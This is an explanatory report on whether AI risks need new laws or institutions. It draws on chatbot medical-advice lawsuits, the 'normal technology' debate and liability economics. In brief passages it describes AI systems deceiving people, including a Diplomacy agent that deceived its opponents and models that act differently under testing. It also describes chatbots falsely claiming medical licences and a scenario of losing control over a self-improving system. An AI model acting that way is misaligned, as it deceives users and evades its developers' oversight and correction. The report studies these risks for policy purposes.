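# Which AI risks need new governance tools, and which can existing institutions handle?

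## What does it mean to call AI exceptional, and what counts as a new governance tool?

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions and company practices that control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the law involved is older than AI. Courts award damages for injuries, medical boards pursue people who practice without a license, and consumer agencies sue over false advertising, whether or not a computer was involved. *AI exceptionalism* is the view that AI differs enough from earlier technologies to need its own laws or institutions. Its critics think that courts, regulators, professional boards and laws that weren't created for AI can *absorb* most of the risks, which means handling them with at most new powers, staff or guidance. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split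 among people who work on AI policy. The debate is not settled, but US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

### One injury, several authorities

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, began using OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in June 2024. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which opened his lawsuit, he first asked about geography, politics and the Bible, then increasingly about his own health, and eventually uploaded X-rays and lab results. The complaint alleges that the chatbot diagnosed a nervous system disorder and drew up a recovery plan. It allegedly advised him to stay in a recliner and to treat his dizzy spells as serious only after eight to ten more episodes. On July 13, 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him, and his doctors thought immobility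 was the likely cause. This account comes from Winters's side of the lawsuit. OpenAI responded that it does not intend the chatbot to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

Winters sued in a California state court in July 2026. His eight claims include defective design, failure to warn and the unauthorized practice of medicine, according to *AI in Health Care*, a summary of the case by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. One claim is based on a recent California law about AI and health, but the suit relies mainly on ordinary injury law.

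A medical board can also act. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine took Character Technologies to court over Character.AI, the company's service for chatting with invented characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry." He typed that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie offered an assessment, claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid license number. By then the character had had about 45,500 interactions with users. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act allows the board to seek an injunction (a court order to stop) without showing that anyone was hurt, so the board can act before there is a patient like Winters. In MDLinx's *When AI plays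 doctor*, Character.AI's spokesperson said users' safety was the company's highest priority.

Consumer law offers another route. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026 under its statute against unfair or deceptive practices, as EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it was giving people dangerous medical advice. Data protection law also applies to the uploaded records. California has amended its privacy act to clarify that it covers personal information in an AI system's output, so a Californian whose X-rays surfaced in someone else's chat could complain to the state's privacy agency. A European could go to a national data protection authority. Cooley's *AI chatbots medical claims draw regulatory scrutiny* (2026), another law firm's review, adds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

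### Companies, models and the timing of rules

A *developer* trains a model, and a *deployer* puts it to use. OpenAI was both for Winters. A hospital that builds an appointment assistant on a model it rents from someone else is only a deployer.

The model behind ChatGPT is a *foundation model*, meaning that its developer trained it on very broad data and people can put it to many uses. Wang and colleagues prefer the term "general-purpose AI" and contrast it with task-specific systems, such as one that scores loan applications. Engineers train a loan-scoring system on past applications with their known outcomes, and it learns to predict the outcome. For a language model, they hide words in enormous quantities of text and train the model to fill them in. This method, called self-supervision, produces a model that can do many things nobody specifically trained it to do.

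That generality makes foundation models hard to regulate. An examiner can check a loan-scoring system against loans whose outcomes are known, but a foundation model has no single task to check. Wang and colleagues argue that rules aimed at such a model tend to rely on technical properties, such as its size, that are easy to measure but often poor indicators of harm. One such rule is a *compute threshold*, which applies a legal duty to any model whose training took more than a set amount of computation. Legislators use these thresholds to identify *frontier models*, the most capable foundation models at a given time. Which models qualify changes with every round of releases.

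*Ex ante regulation* requires a company to take steps before harm happens, such as testing, disclosure or getting official approval. *Ex post liability* is the duty to pay for harm afterward. The two overlap because a company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful now. That reason weakens when the company is *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay in full for the harm it may cause.

### How the main legal tools work

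Under *negligence*, an injured person has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person or company would, and so caused the injury. If a chatbot is involved, much of the trial is likely to be about what counts as reasonable care, because even the chatbot's maker cannot fully predict its answers. *Strict liability* removes that question, so a firm that blasts rock with dynamite has to pay for its neighbors' cracked walls however careful it was.

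*Product liability* is the special set of rules that hold producers legally responsible for harm caused by defective products. The defect may lie in how the producer made a particular item, in the design of the whole product line, or in missing warnings. American plaintiffs often plead a design defect under both strict liability and negligence, as Winters did, in case one claim fails.

*Professional licensing* bars people from certain work unless they pass an entry test and accept discipline by a board, which can revoke their license. This system doesn't fit software well. California's position, which Alston & Bird (2026) quote in a client advisory, is that only human medical professionals can hold a license to practice medicine there. Under that position, a chatbot can't get a license even if it could pass the exam.

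*Data provenance* is the record of where data came from, who may use it and how it was changed. Some provenance rules govern the data that goes into a model. Illinois requires a company to get consent before it collects biometric data such as face scans, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer agency, has ordered companies to delete models they trained on misused data. Other rules govern a model's output, such as a California law that requires developers of generative AI to make it possible to watermark content and trace its origin.

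### Three claims inside one word

People who call AI exceptional may mean that the law has a gap, either because no rule forbids the conduct or because no rule gives the victim a remedy. For example, legislators in nearly every US state decided that older statutes did not deal adequately with sexual deepfakes (fabricated intimate images of real people) and passed laws against them. But such gaps can be narrow and quick to close. In 2025, California enacted a statute that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. There is little sign of a gap in the Winters case, though a court may still find one.

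Or they may mean that the law is adequate but the institution lacks the knowledge, staff or powers to apply it. For example, a month after Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reported that chatbots on five other websites gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when a journalist prompted them. If the state is reading its statute correctly, the statute covers those sites too, but someone still has to find each one, build a case and go to court. A regulator investigating psychological harm faces a different obstacle, because the companies often have sole control of the data on how people use their products.

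The most ambitious claim is that AI can cause a kind of harm that no institution was designed to handle. The harm might be too large for any company to pay for, or it might begin in a laboratory before there is a product, a customer or a plaintiff. Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent. Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, accepts that precedent but doubts that AI is comparable. She argues that older statutes can usually be stretched to cover AI, and that there is no agreed line between a useful system and one too dangerous to build, whereas the line between conventional and nuclear weapons was clear. The lack of a clear line makes a rule hard to write, but it doesn't settle how bad the harm could be.

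Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. If Pennsylvania cannot police every chatbot, that is a reason to hire more investigators and perhaps to impose heavier penalties, but it does not by itself show that the country needs an AI agency.

### A scale of four steps

The possible verdicts on a risk run from no change at all to a new institution. Each has a precedent outside AI.

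1. Existing law suffices. In 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, a feature that told users' friends what they had bought on other websites. Almost 70,000 people signed a petition, advertisers withdrew and users filed class actions. Facebook shut the feature down and paid $9.5 million to set up a privacy foundation. Kreps gives most of the credit to users and advertisers, but the courts they turned to needed no new statute.
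2. An existing body needs more powers or staff. The FDA once had to wait until most medical devices were on sale before it could act against them. After the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured thousands of women, Congress gave the agency power in 1976 to demand evidence of safety beforehand for the riskiest devices.
3. A new rule is needed that an existing body can enforce. Britain's Gambling Commission requires online operators to interrupt players with reminders of how long they have been playing, and it bans features that place bets automatically. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest the reminders as a model for chatbots that people find hard to put down.
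4. A new institution is needed. Congress found no existing law that fitted nuclear weapons, so in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 it created the Atomic Energy Commission to control them.

A new governance tool, on this scale, is either a new rule or a new institution. More inspectors for an old agency do not count, however much they cost. The line between a power and a rule is blurry, since the 1976 act also put new duties on manufacturers. To tell them apart, it helps to look at what was missing. The FDA lacked the authority to act in time, while British operators lacked instructions on what to build.

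### Where the law can intervene

A legislator also has to decide whom a measure should bind. Curl and Rozenshtein trace the path from a chip to an injured person and identify seven points where the law can intervene.

| Point of intervention | Example of a measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and makers | Export controls on advanced chips | Hits medical research as hard as weapons work |
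| Cloud providers, which rent out computing power | Identity checks on foreign customers | Customers can move to providers abroad |
| Data suppliers | Consent before collecting biometric data | Suppliers can work from laxer jurisdictions |
| Model developers | Published safety plans and incident reports, as in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody has a firm definition of "safe enough" |
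| Deployers | Illinois's ban on AI therapy chatbots | One product may straddle several agencies' fields |
| Enabling platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks | Identity checks on buyers of dangerous chemicals | Small error rates affect millions of transactions |
| End users | Existing law on fraud, hacking and malpractice | Acts only after the harm, and culprits can hide |

Measures near the top of the table are powerful because so few companies operate there. Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design, and the Dutch company ASML supplies all the machines that print the most advanced chips. A government that controls those companies' sales can hinder foreign or anonymous wrongdoers whom no court could reach. These measures are also blunt, because they restrict chips whether the buyer would use them to develop a vaccine or a weapon. Further down the table, officials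 can see what a system is doing and to whom. Many existing agencies work at that level, including the FTC, the FDA and the national regulators of workplace discrimination and road safety, and they can often act without new legislation.

Choosing where to intervene is hard even for a familiar harm. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a system that produces plausible but false medical information. The developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, a platform could have labeled the output, and the user could have checked with a doctor. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, tends to place the duty on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, but reasonable people will disagree about who that is.

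The map traces a product's path to a customer. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without release. A model used this way may never reach the outside deployers and users over whom most agencies have authority.

### The risks to judge

This report rates six risks from frontier AI on the four-step scale. Curl and Rozenshtein also list biased automated decisions and job losses, which raise questions of discrimination and labor policy that go well beyond frontier models.

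- Faulty products injure people through bad answers or bad actions. Besides the Winters case, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) describes a family's claim that ChatGPT recommended the mixture of drugs on which their son overdosed.
- Substitution for professionals occurs when AI does the work of doctors, lawyers or therapists without the training, duties and discipline that come with a license. Good advice from an unlicensed system raises this problem as much as bad advice does.
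- Misuse of data covers both the material that developers take for training and the secrets that users confide. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media to build a face-recognition service, and a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric law and other states' privacy laws ended in a $50 million settlement.
- Help with weapons and cyberattacks ranges from convincing fraudulent emails to guidance on biological or chemical weapons. Defenders use many of the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses, so a ban on the ability hurts them as well.
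- Mass persuasion is the use of AI to shift opinions at scale, with fabricated images or with tireless argument. American regulators have limited room here: federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California on free-speech grounds.
- Loss of control means that a capable system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot stop or correct it. It needs no malicious user and no sale, and it could start during internal deployment.

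## How strong are the arguments for and against treating AI as exceptional?

The best-known argument against AI exceptionalism is about speed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, made it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so calling AI normal doesn't mean they think it is minor. They argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs, and that institutions will shape its effects much as they shaped those of earlier tools.

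### Why institutions may have time

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three activities that people often lump together as AI progress. Researchers invent methods, such as the large language model. Companies build applications with them. People and organizations then adopt the applications, which usually means changing how they work. Methods can improve suddenly, but applications take longer, and adoption takes longer still. Applications take time because a company learns slowly when its mistakes have serious consequences. The game-playing program AlphaZero needed only hours of practice against itself, while developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades of cautious trials.

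People who argue against treating AI as exceptional cite electric power as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

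Adoption is slowest where errors can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts individual behavior, such as committing a crime or mistreating a child, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are riskier because their mistakes are hard to catch in advance. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on treatment that doctors had already started.

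Regulators also slow things down, and they can add new restrictions when a danger appears. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast.

If AI causes harm gradually and mostly through how it is used, policymakers don't need to predict every harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to aim for *resilience*, the capacity to keep functioning through a shock, by setting up early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Several of these measures count as new rules on the four-step scale, so the "normal technology" view does not imply that existing law is enough.

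In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the same two writers corrected some misreadings. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still have unpredictable effects. The harm that flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health surprised most observers, while widely predicted election manipulation had not happened. They also wrote that how disappointing or impressive a new model is isn't evidence for or against their view, because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities grow quickly.

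The argument about dangerous uses covers hospitals and insurers, which have committees, lawyers and regulators to slow them down, but leaves out people who use chatbots on their own. Scott Winters needed only an account to have a chatbot plan his recovery, while a hospital would need long validation before allowing that for a patient. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, which is easier to defend for institutions than for people who take their X-rays to a chatbot at home.

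### Adoption and capability in 2026

Business adoption is still gradual. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports Census Bureau figures showing that 25.0 percent of US establishments use AI and another 28.2 percent expect to start within six months. Fortune (2026) reported a March reading of about 19 percent. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so these two readings can be compared with each other but not with older ones. Adoption is 2.3 points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. It is also uneven, exceeding 60 percent in computing and publishing, while growth is slowing among the smallest firms.

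Surveys of workers support the same conclusion. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28 percent of US employees say they use AI at least weekly. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort. This resembles the early decades of electrification, when factories had electric motors but had not yet rearranged their machines.

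By one measure, OpenAI's models have improved faster since February 2026. In November 2026 OpenAI published log-perplexity scores for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

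The significance of that bend is disputed. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter called gw on the forum LessWrong suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from the delayed research all at once. If so, the bend is partly a catch-up and may not last. Epoch AI, a research group, examined capabilities more broadly and found that progress sped up when companies introduced "reasoning" models, though one of its four metrics showed no acceleration. Another METR analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. For regulators, gw's explanation is only mildly comforting, because they would still have only a few months to react to two years of progress.

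None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted slow adoption alongside fast progress, but slow adoption doesn't prove them right either. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, points out that slow adoption by institutions is evidence about the institutions, not about AI. It is more useful to ask whether a given harm can occur before AI is widely adopted.

### Which harms wait for adoption

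| Risk | What has to spread before serious harm occurs | Does slow adoption by institutions buy time? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty products | Use by the public, with total harm growing as use grows | Some, but consumers have not waited for institutions |
| Substitution for professionals | Use by patients and clients | Yes inside hospitals and law firms, less at home |
| Misuse of data | Use, for secrets that people confide; nothing, for material taken for training | Not for training data |
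| Weapons and cyberattacks | Use by one competent attacker | Very little |
| Mass persuasion | Use by a few operators with a large audience | Little, since the audience need not use AI |
| Loss of control | Use inside a single developer | No |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a would-be poisoner still has to buy materials and a hacker still needs a vulnerable computer, so existing defenses at those points still matter. That is a good reason to strengthen those defenses, but it has nothing to do with slow adoption. If attackers take up a tool faster than hospitals and banks do, slow adoption by these defenders makes matters worse.

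Loss of control is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. The core causal claim of their thesis, as stated in their follow-up, is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Internal deployment fits that claim only if a company's use of its own model counts as deployment, and such use lacks the usual checks from customers and regulators such as the FDA. In their essay, they judged a sudden moment of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI in a repeating cycle, less likely than a gradual increase in automation, and in the follow-up they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it. By December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer was treating it as something to guard against now. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, given how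 uncertain they are about whether models will do what people intend.

Their fallback argument is that self-improvement would not matter much, because the real limits on an AI system's power are external, such as access to money, machinery and permission to act, and the system can't overcome them by redesigning itself. This may well be right about a hospital or a power grid. It is less convincing about the developer's own computers, where the system already has access and the company decides what it is permitted to do.

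### Generality and opacity

Exceptionalists also point to features of the technology itself, such as its generality. Electricity has even more uses than a language model, yet the United States has no single regulator for all of them. Building inspectors check wiring and the FDA checks pacemakers, because the dangers have little in common beyond the current.

Wang and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. The same model raises questions about suitable content when it writes children's stories, confidentiality when it drafts legal documents, and security when it writes code. They criticize a New Mexico bill that would have required developers to disclose the "factors in the data" behind a system's output. A bank can do that for a loan-scoring system, but the requirement makes little sense for a chatbot. Generality is therefore more a reason to leave each use to whoever already understands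 it than to create a single AI regulator.

The remaining argument for treating AI as exceptional is that many products may depend on one general-purpose model. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, a law review article about rare and extreme harms from AI, warns that a single failure in such a model could reach all of them. Software has had this problem before. In the 2000s, malicious programs called worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. But a clinic that rents a model usually can't examine or repair it. Requiring developers to tell their business customers about known flaws would address much of this problem, and a consumer agency could enforce the requirement.

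Regulators can govern a technology that nobody fully understands, as long as it can be tested reliably. The closest parallel to AI's opacity is in medicine. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Drug regulators handle such gaps by asking for controlled trials, which show whether a treatment works even when nobody knows why.

Testing is less reliable for general-purpose models than for drugs, because the models have no clear target like the disease in a drug trial. Kolt notes that testers find only the abilities they look for, and gives the example of an AI agent that learned to play the strategy game Diplomacy and, unexpectedly, to deceive its human opponents. A model, unlike a drug, may also behave differently because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call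 it an engineering problem and observe that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect a model's internals. Only people with access to the internals have that advantage, and most of them work for the developer. Outside testers would need a new rule or power that gives them a right of access.

### Systems that act and files that copy

The law has long experience with things that act on their own. Employers pay for many of the wrongs their employees commit at work, and a farmer pays when his cattle trample a neighbor's crops. Kolt compares a misaligned AI system to a familiar problem in company law, that of an agent who is supposed to serve someone else's interests but is expensive to supervise. Regulators have managed autonomous machines too. Narayanan and Kapoor say self-driving cars are safe partly because officials can revoke a company's license. Cruise lost its license and fell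 behind Waymo, which had been more cautious.

The threat of lost wages or prison can deter an employee but not an AI agent, so any deterrent has to work on the company behind it. An agent can also do a great deal before a supervisor notices. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest borrowing controls from other kinds of engineering, such as giving the system the least access it needs, making its actions reversible, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit. Regulators can require these controls where companies won't adopt them voluntarily, much as they required circuit breakers on stock exchanges. Autonomous action is therefore a reason for particular safety requirements, but a weak reason to create a new agency.

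The US government has already tried and failed to restrict software that is easy to copy. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption software as a munition and limited its export. The code spread anyway, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect attempts to confine powerful AI to fail too, because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They call such attempts *nonproliferation*, a term from nuclear policy.

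Copying also makes it harder to use recalls, one of the most useful tools in consumer protection. A regulator can order a recall of cars with faulty brakes, but once a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded. The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which a rule can affect every copy. This supports requiring developers to test models before publication, at least the most capable ones. It does not support a general ban on open models, which let independent researchers study risks and give defenders tools of their own.

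### The size of the harm

Kolt uses "black swan", a term from the risk writer Nassim Taleb, to mean an extreme event that hardly anyone predicts and everyone can explain afterward. His examples include the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. He argues that the market won't prevent an AI black swan because developers are under pressure to outpace their competitors and would bear only a small part of any widespread damage they caused.

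Kolt found three gaps in the American and European proposals of the time. They paid too little attention to general-purpose systems, to the spread of AI to malicious users, and to damage to social and political institutions. He offers five principles to close these gaps. Regulators should explicitly aim to anticipate large-scale harm, use several different strategies that are unlikely to fail together, prefer strategies that can grow with the technology, keep experimenting, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they weigh costs against benefits. Since he wrote, laws such as California's SB 53 have made some developers publish safety plans, so the gaps are narrower now. His principles also leave open who should carry them out, and most would suit an existing agency as well as a new one.

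Narayanan and Kapoor reply with examples from industrial history. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies cut corners on safety to compete, until regulation made them bear the cost of their carelessness. This argument is persuasive for accidents that are frequent, local and visible. Steamboat boilers exploded often enough for inspectors to learn why. With a one-time disaster, inspectors have no earlier cases to learn from, and there may be no company left that can pay for the damage.

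The precedents for harm on that scale include new institutions, such as the Atomic Energy Commission. The United States and other countries still license each nuclear power station separately. Narayanan and Kapoor, who leave military AI out of their analysis, prefer to compare AI with nuclear power than with nuclear weapons because the effects of accidents are mostly local. They also note that fear of accidents led to a backlash in many countries that severely limited the use of nuclear power. Anyone who cites the nuclear precedent in support of new institutions should also take that backlash into account.

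There is no agreement that the danger from AI is real, whereas in 1946 nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do. Large potential harm is a strong argument for finding out more, but a much weaker one for a licensing system, because officials would not yet know which applications to refuse.

### Knowledge inside a few companies

Banking regulators have long dealt with concentrated knowledge. A bank knows far more about its loans than any outsider, so government examiners read its files. They can demand documents whether or not the bank wants to share them, and the law keeps what they find confidential, including from the bank's competitors.

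No AI evaluator has that position. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the company gave it unusually deep access. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say that material had been redacted. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but readers still have to accept the conclusions largely on trust.

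Commercial incentives make this hard to fix voluntarily. Kaplan acknowledges that developers rarely share the kind of training data that OpenAI published in November. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saying that publishing showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. Pachocki thought the safety benefit was worth it, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own figures, but another company could decide next year not to publish.

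An examiner with legal powers and a duty of secrecy would remove most of that conflict, because a company could show its results to the government without showing them to its rivals. This feature has the clearest precedent of any on the exceptionalists' list, but also the clearest gap. Few agencies employ people who could interpret what a company showed them, so they would need expert staff as well as a legal right of access.

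### The law of the horse

Whichever feature of AI is said to be exceptional, skeptics can object that people declare each new technology unprecedented. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch raised this objection against AI exceptionalism in December 2025, but the classic version is about the internet. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that the subject made about as much sense as "the law of the horse." Courts decide many cases about horses, including sales, kicks, races and veterinary bills. Easterbrook argued that students who want to understand these cases should study contracts and torts, because a course on horses would collect the cases without teaching the principles that explain them.

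Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in 1999 that people could learn something general from the internet about how rules work. Law constrains people, but so do social norms, prices and the way a place is built. A shopkeeper who sells pornographic magazines can usually see that a customer is a child. Someone running a website in the 1990s could not, because the site's designers had not built in a way to check. But designers can change code, and lawmakers can tell them to. How easily the law can regulate an online activity therefore depends partly on how people choose to design it.

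Both men turned out to be partly right. American courts handled most online fraud, defamation and broken contracts with existing law, as Easterbrook expected. Congress also passed new rules where the old ones did not fit. A 1998 statute protects children's privacy online, and a 2000 statute, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite with approval, gives electronic signatures legal force. Congress had the FTC enforce the children's law and never created a general internet agency. This history supports new rules enforced by existing bodies, the third step on the scale.

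Lessig's point applies quite directly to AI. How a developer builds an AI agent determines whether it keeps a record of its actions, identifies itself as a machine or stops on command. If developers leave those features out, courts applying ordinary tort law will have trouble establishing afterward what happened. Legislators can require these features without deciding whether AI is a new kind of being.

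*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the objection from past false alarms proves too much, since anyone could use it to show that no change will ever be larger than the ones before. Its example is chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch in 1997. Kasparov then argued for years that a human with a computer would beat any computer alone, which stopped being true in about 2013. Levy's first bet was sound, but winning it gave him no way to predict when computers would overtake people. Still, the example shows only that skeptics can be wrong about ability, since chess computers did not require a new institution.

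### The cost of a wrong bet

Policymakers can correct most regulatory mistakes. If they wrongly treat AI as normal, however, they might not be able to correct the mistake once people have lost control of a powerful system or a pathogen has spread. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their follow-up that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale" rather than slightly wrong. Someone who considers AI exceptional would add that a small chance of a permanent loss deserves more weight than a large chance of a temporary one.

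They resist that calculation because they don't trust the probabilities. Insurers can price car accidents from past records, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and expert guesses differ by orders of magnitude. They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further observations resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is different, in their view, because it depends on events that nobody can find out in advance. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the risk from AI is like the risk of nuclear war in this respect.

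The dispute matters less for policy than it seems. If AI is like the asteroid, the right response is to improve measurement quickly, by funding it and giving the people who do it the access they need. If AI is like nuclear war, more measurement won't remove the danger, but policymakers will still want to know when it is rising. The risk is therefore worth measuring even if it is speculative, and the evidence that capabilities are getting harder to measure makes this work more urgent.

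Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument about the opposite mistake, treating AI as an emergency when it is a normal technology. If a government limited powerful models to a few licensed companies, competition would shrink. More products would depend on the same few models, so one weakness or theft would expose all of them. Defenders would lose access to tools that determined attackers could still build, and fewer independent researchers could study the risks. Such laws also restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that others reasonably reject, and a legislature might not repeal them once the fear had passed.

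They conclude that policymakers should prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove false. This test is sensible, but their recommendation to promote open models and spread authority among several regulators has trouble passing it, since they admit that these steps might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They also advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but governments can't undo the release of a model's weights once others have copies.

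Reporting duties, whistleblower protection and confidential inspection do better on the same test. They add some paperwork but produce useful evidence if AI is a normal technology, and they give some warning if it isn't. The case against drastic measures does not rule them out, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves endorse transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems.

### Which arguments support what

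Two of the arguments for treating AI as exceptional support neither a new rule nor a new institution. Rapid progress in AI capabilities is a reason to act quickly, but it does not show what the law is missing. AI's generality, taken alone, is a reason to rely on the medical boards, consumer agencies and courts that already know its particular uses.

Other features of AI justify specific rules. Because many products share one model, developers should have to pass on what they know about its flaws. Because models are opaque, testers should get better access to them. Systems that act autonomously should come with records of what they do and reliable ways to stop them. Models should also be tested before publication, because copies can't be recalled afterward. Existing agencies could enforce all of these rules, though some would need to hire engineers first.

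The case for a new institution depends on three features occurring together: the possible harm is too large for society to learn by trial and error, it can occur before AI is widely adopted, and a few companies hold the evidence. Existing institutions can manage any one of these. Examiners already handle secretive banks, and prosecutors already pursue crimes that one person can commit. Loss of control over AI has all three features, and AI help with the worst weapons nearly does. For those risks, somebody outside the company needs the authority to inspect the evidence and the skill to understand it, and few existing bodies have both. This supports creating a new oversight function, though an existing agency might be able to house it.

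## How can one tell whether lawsuits are enough or rules are needed in advance?

Law and economics, the study of how legal rules change people's incentives, has had a test for this since the 1980s. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) found that the choice between relying on the threat of lawsuits and setting rules in advance depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

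### The four determinants

One argument for liability is that people who create a risk often know more about it than officials do. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) gives the example of a man who chops down a tree in his backyard. He knows much better than any official whether it might hit his neighbor's garage, and he will use that knowledge if he has to pay for the damage. Officials have the advantage when a danger is obvious to everyone, like speeding past a school, or when understanding it takes specialized research, as with many threats to health and the environment. For AI, the knowledge may be divided between developers, who know more about how their models behave, and governments, which may know more about which pathogens a terrorist could turn into a weapon.

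Ability to pay matters because a lawsuit can't take more than a company has. Hotel fires, dam collapses and explosions, unlike most falling trees, can easily cause more damage than the responsible company can pay for. Shavell thinks this helps explain why governments regulate these larger dangers in advance.

Liability does little to deter even a rich company if nobody sues. Victims may not know who harmed them, the harm may take years to appear, or it may be spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Scott Winters knew which company's chatbot he had used, but the victims of a cyberattack might not know which AI model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a developer can keep logs when people use a model through its servers, but not when they run their own copies. Publishing a model's weights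 can therefore make misuse more likely while reducing the chance of a successful lawsuit.

Liability tends to cost less to administer than rules set in advance, because courts get involved only after harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid even in years without accidents. If ordinary care removed a danger completely, the threat of liability would cost nothing to administer, because there would be no lawsuits. This advantage shrinks when accidents are common, and one rule that prevents thousands of similar injuries may well cost less than thousands of trials.

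### Shavell's model

Shavell turned the first three of these considerations into a mathematical model. A company spends an amount *x* on care, such as testing. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as spending rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. If an accident happens, it does harm worth *h*. Society wants the level of care that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

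*x + p(x)h*

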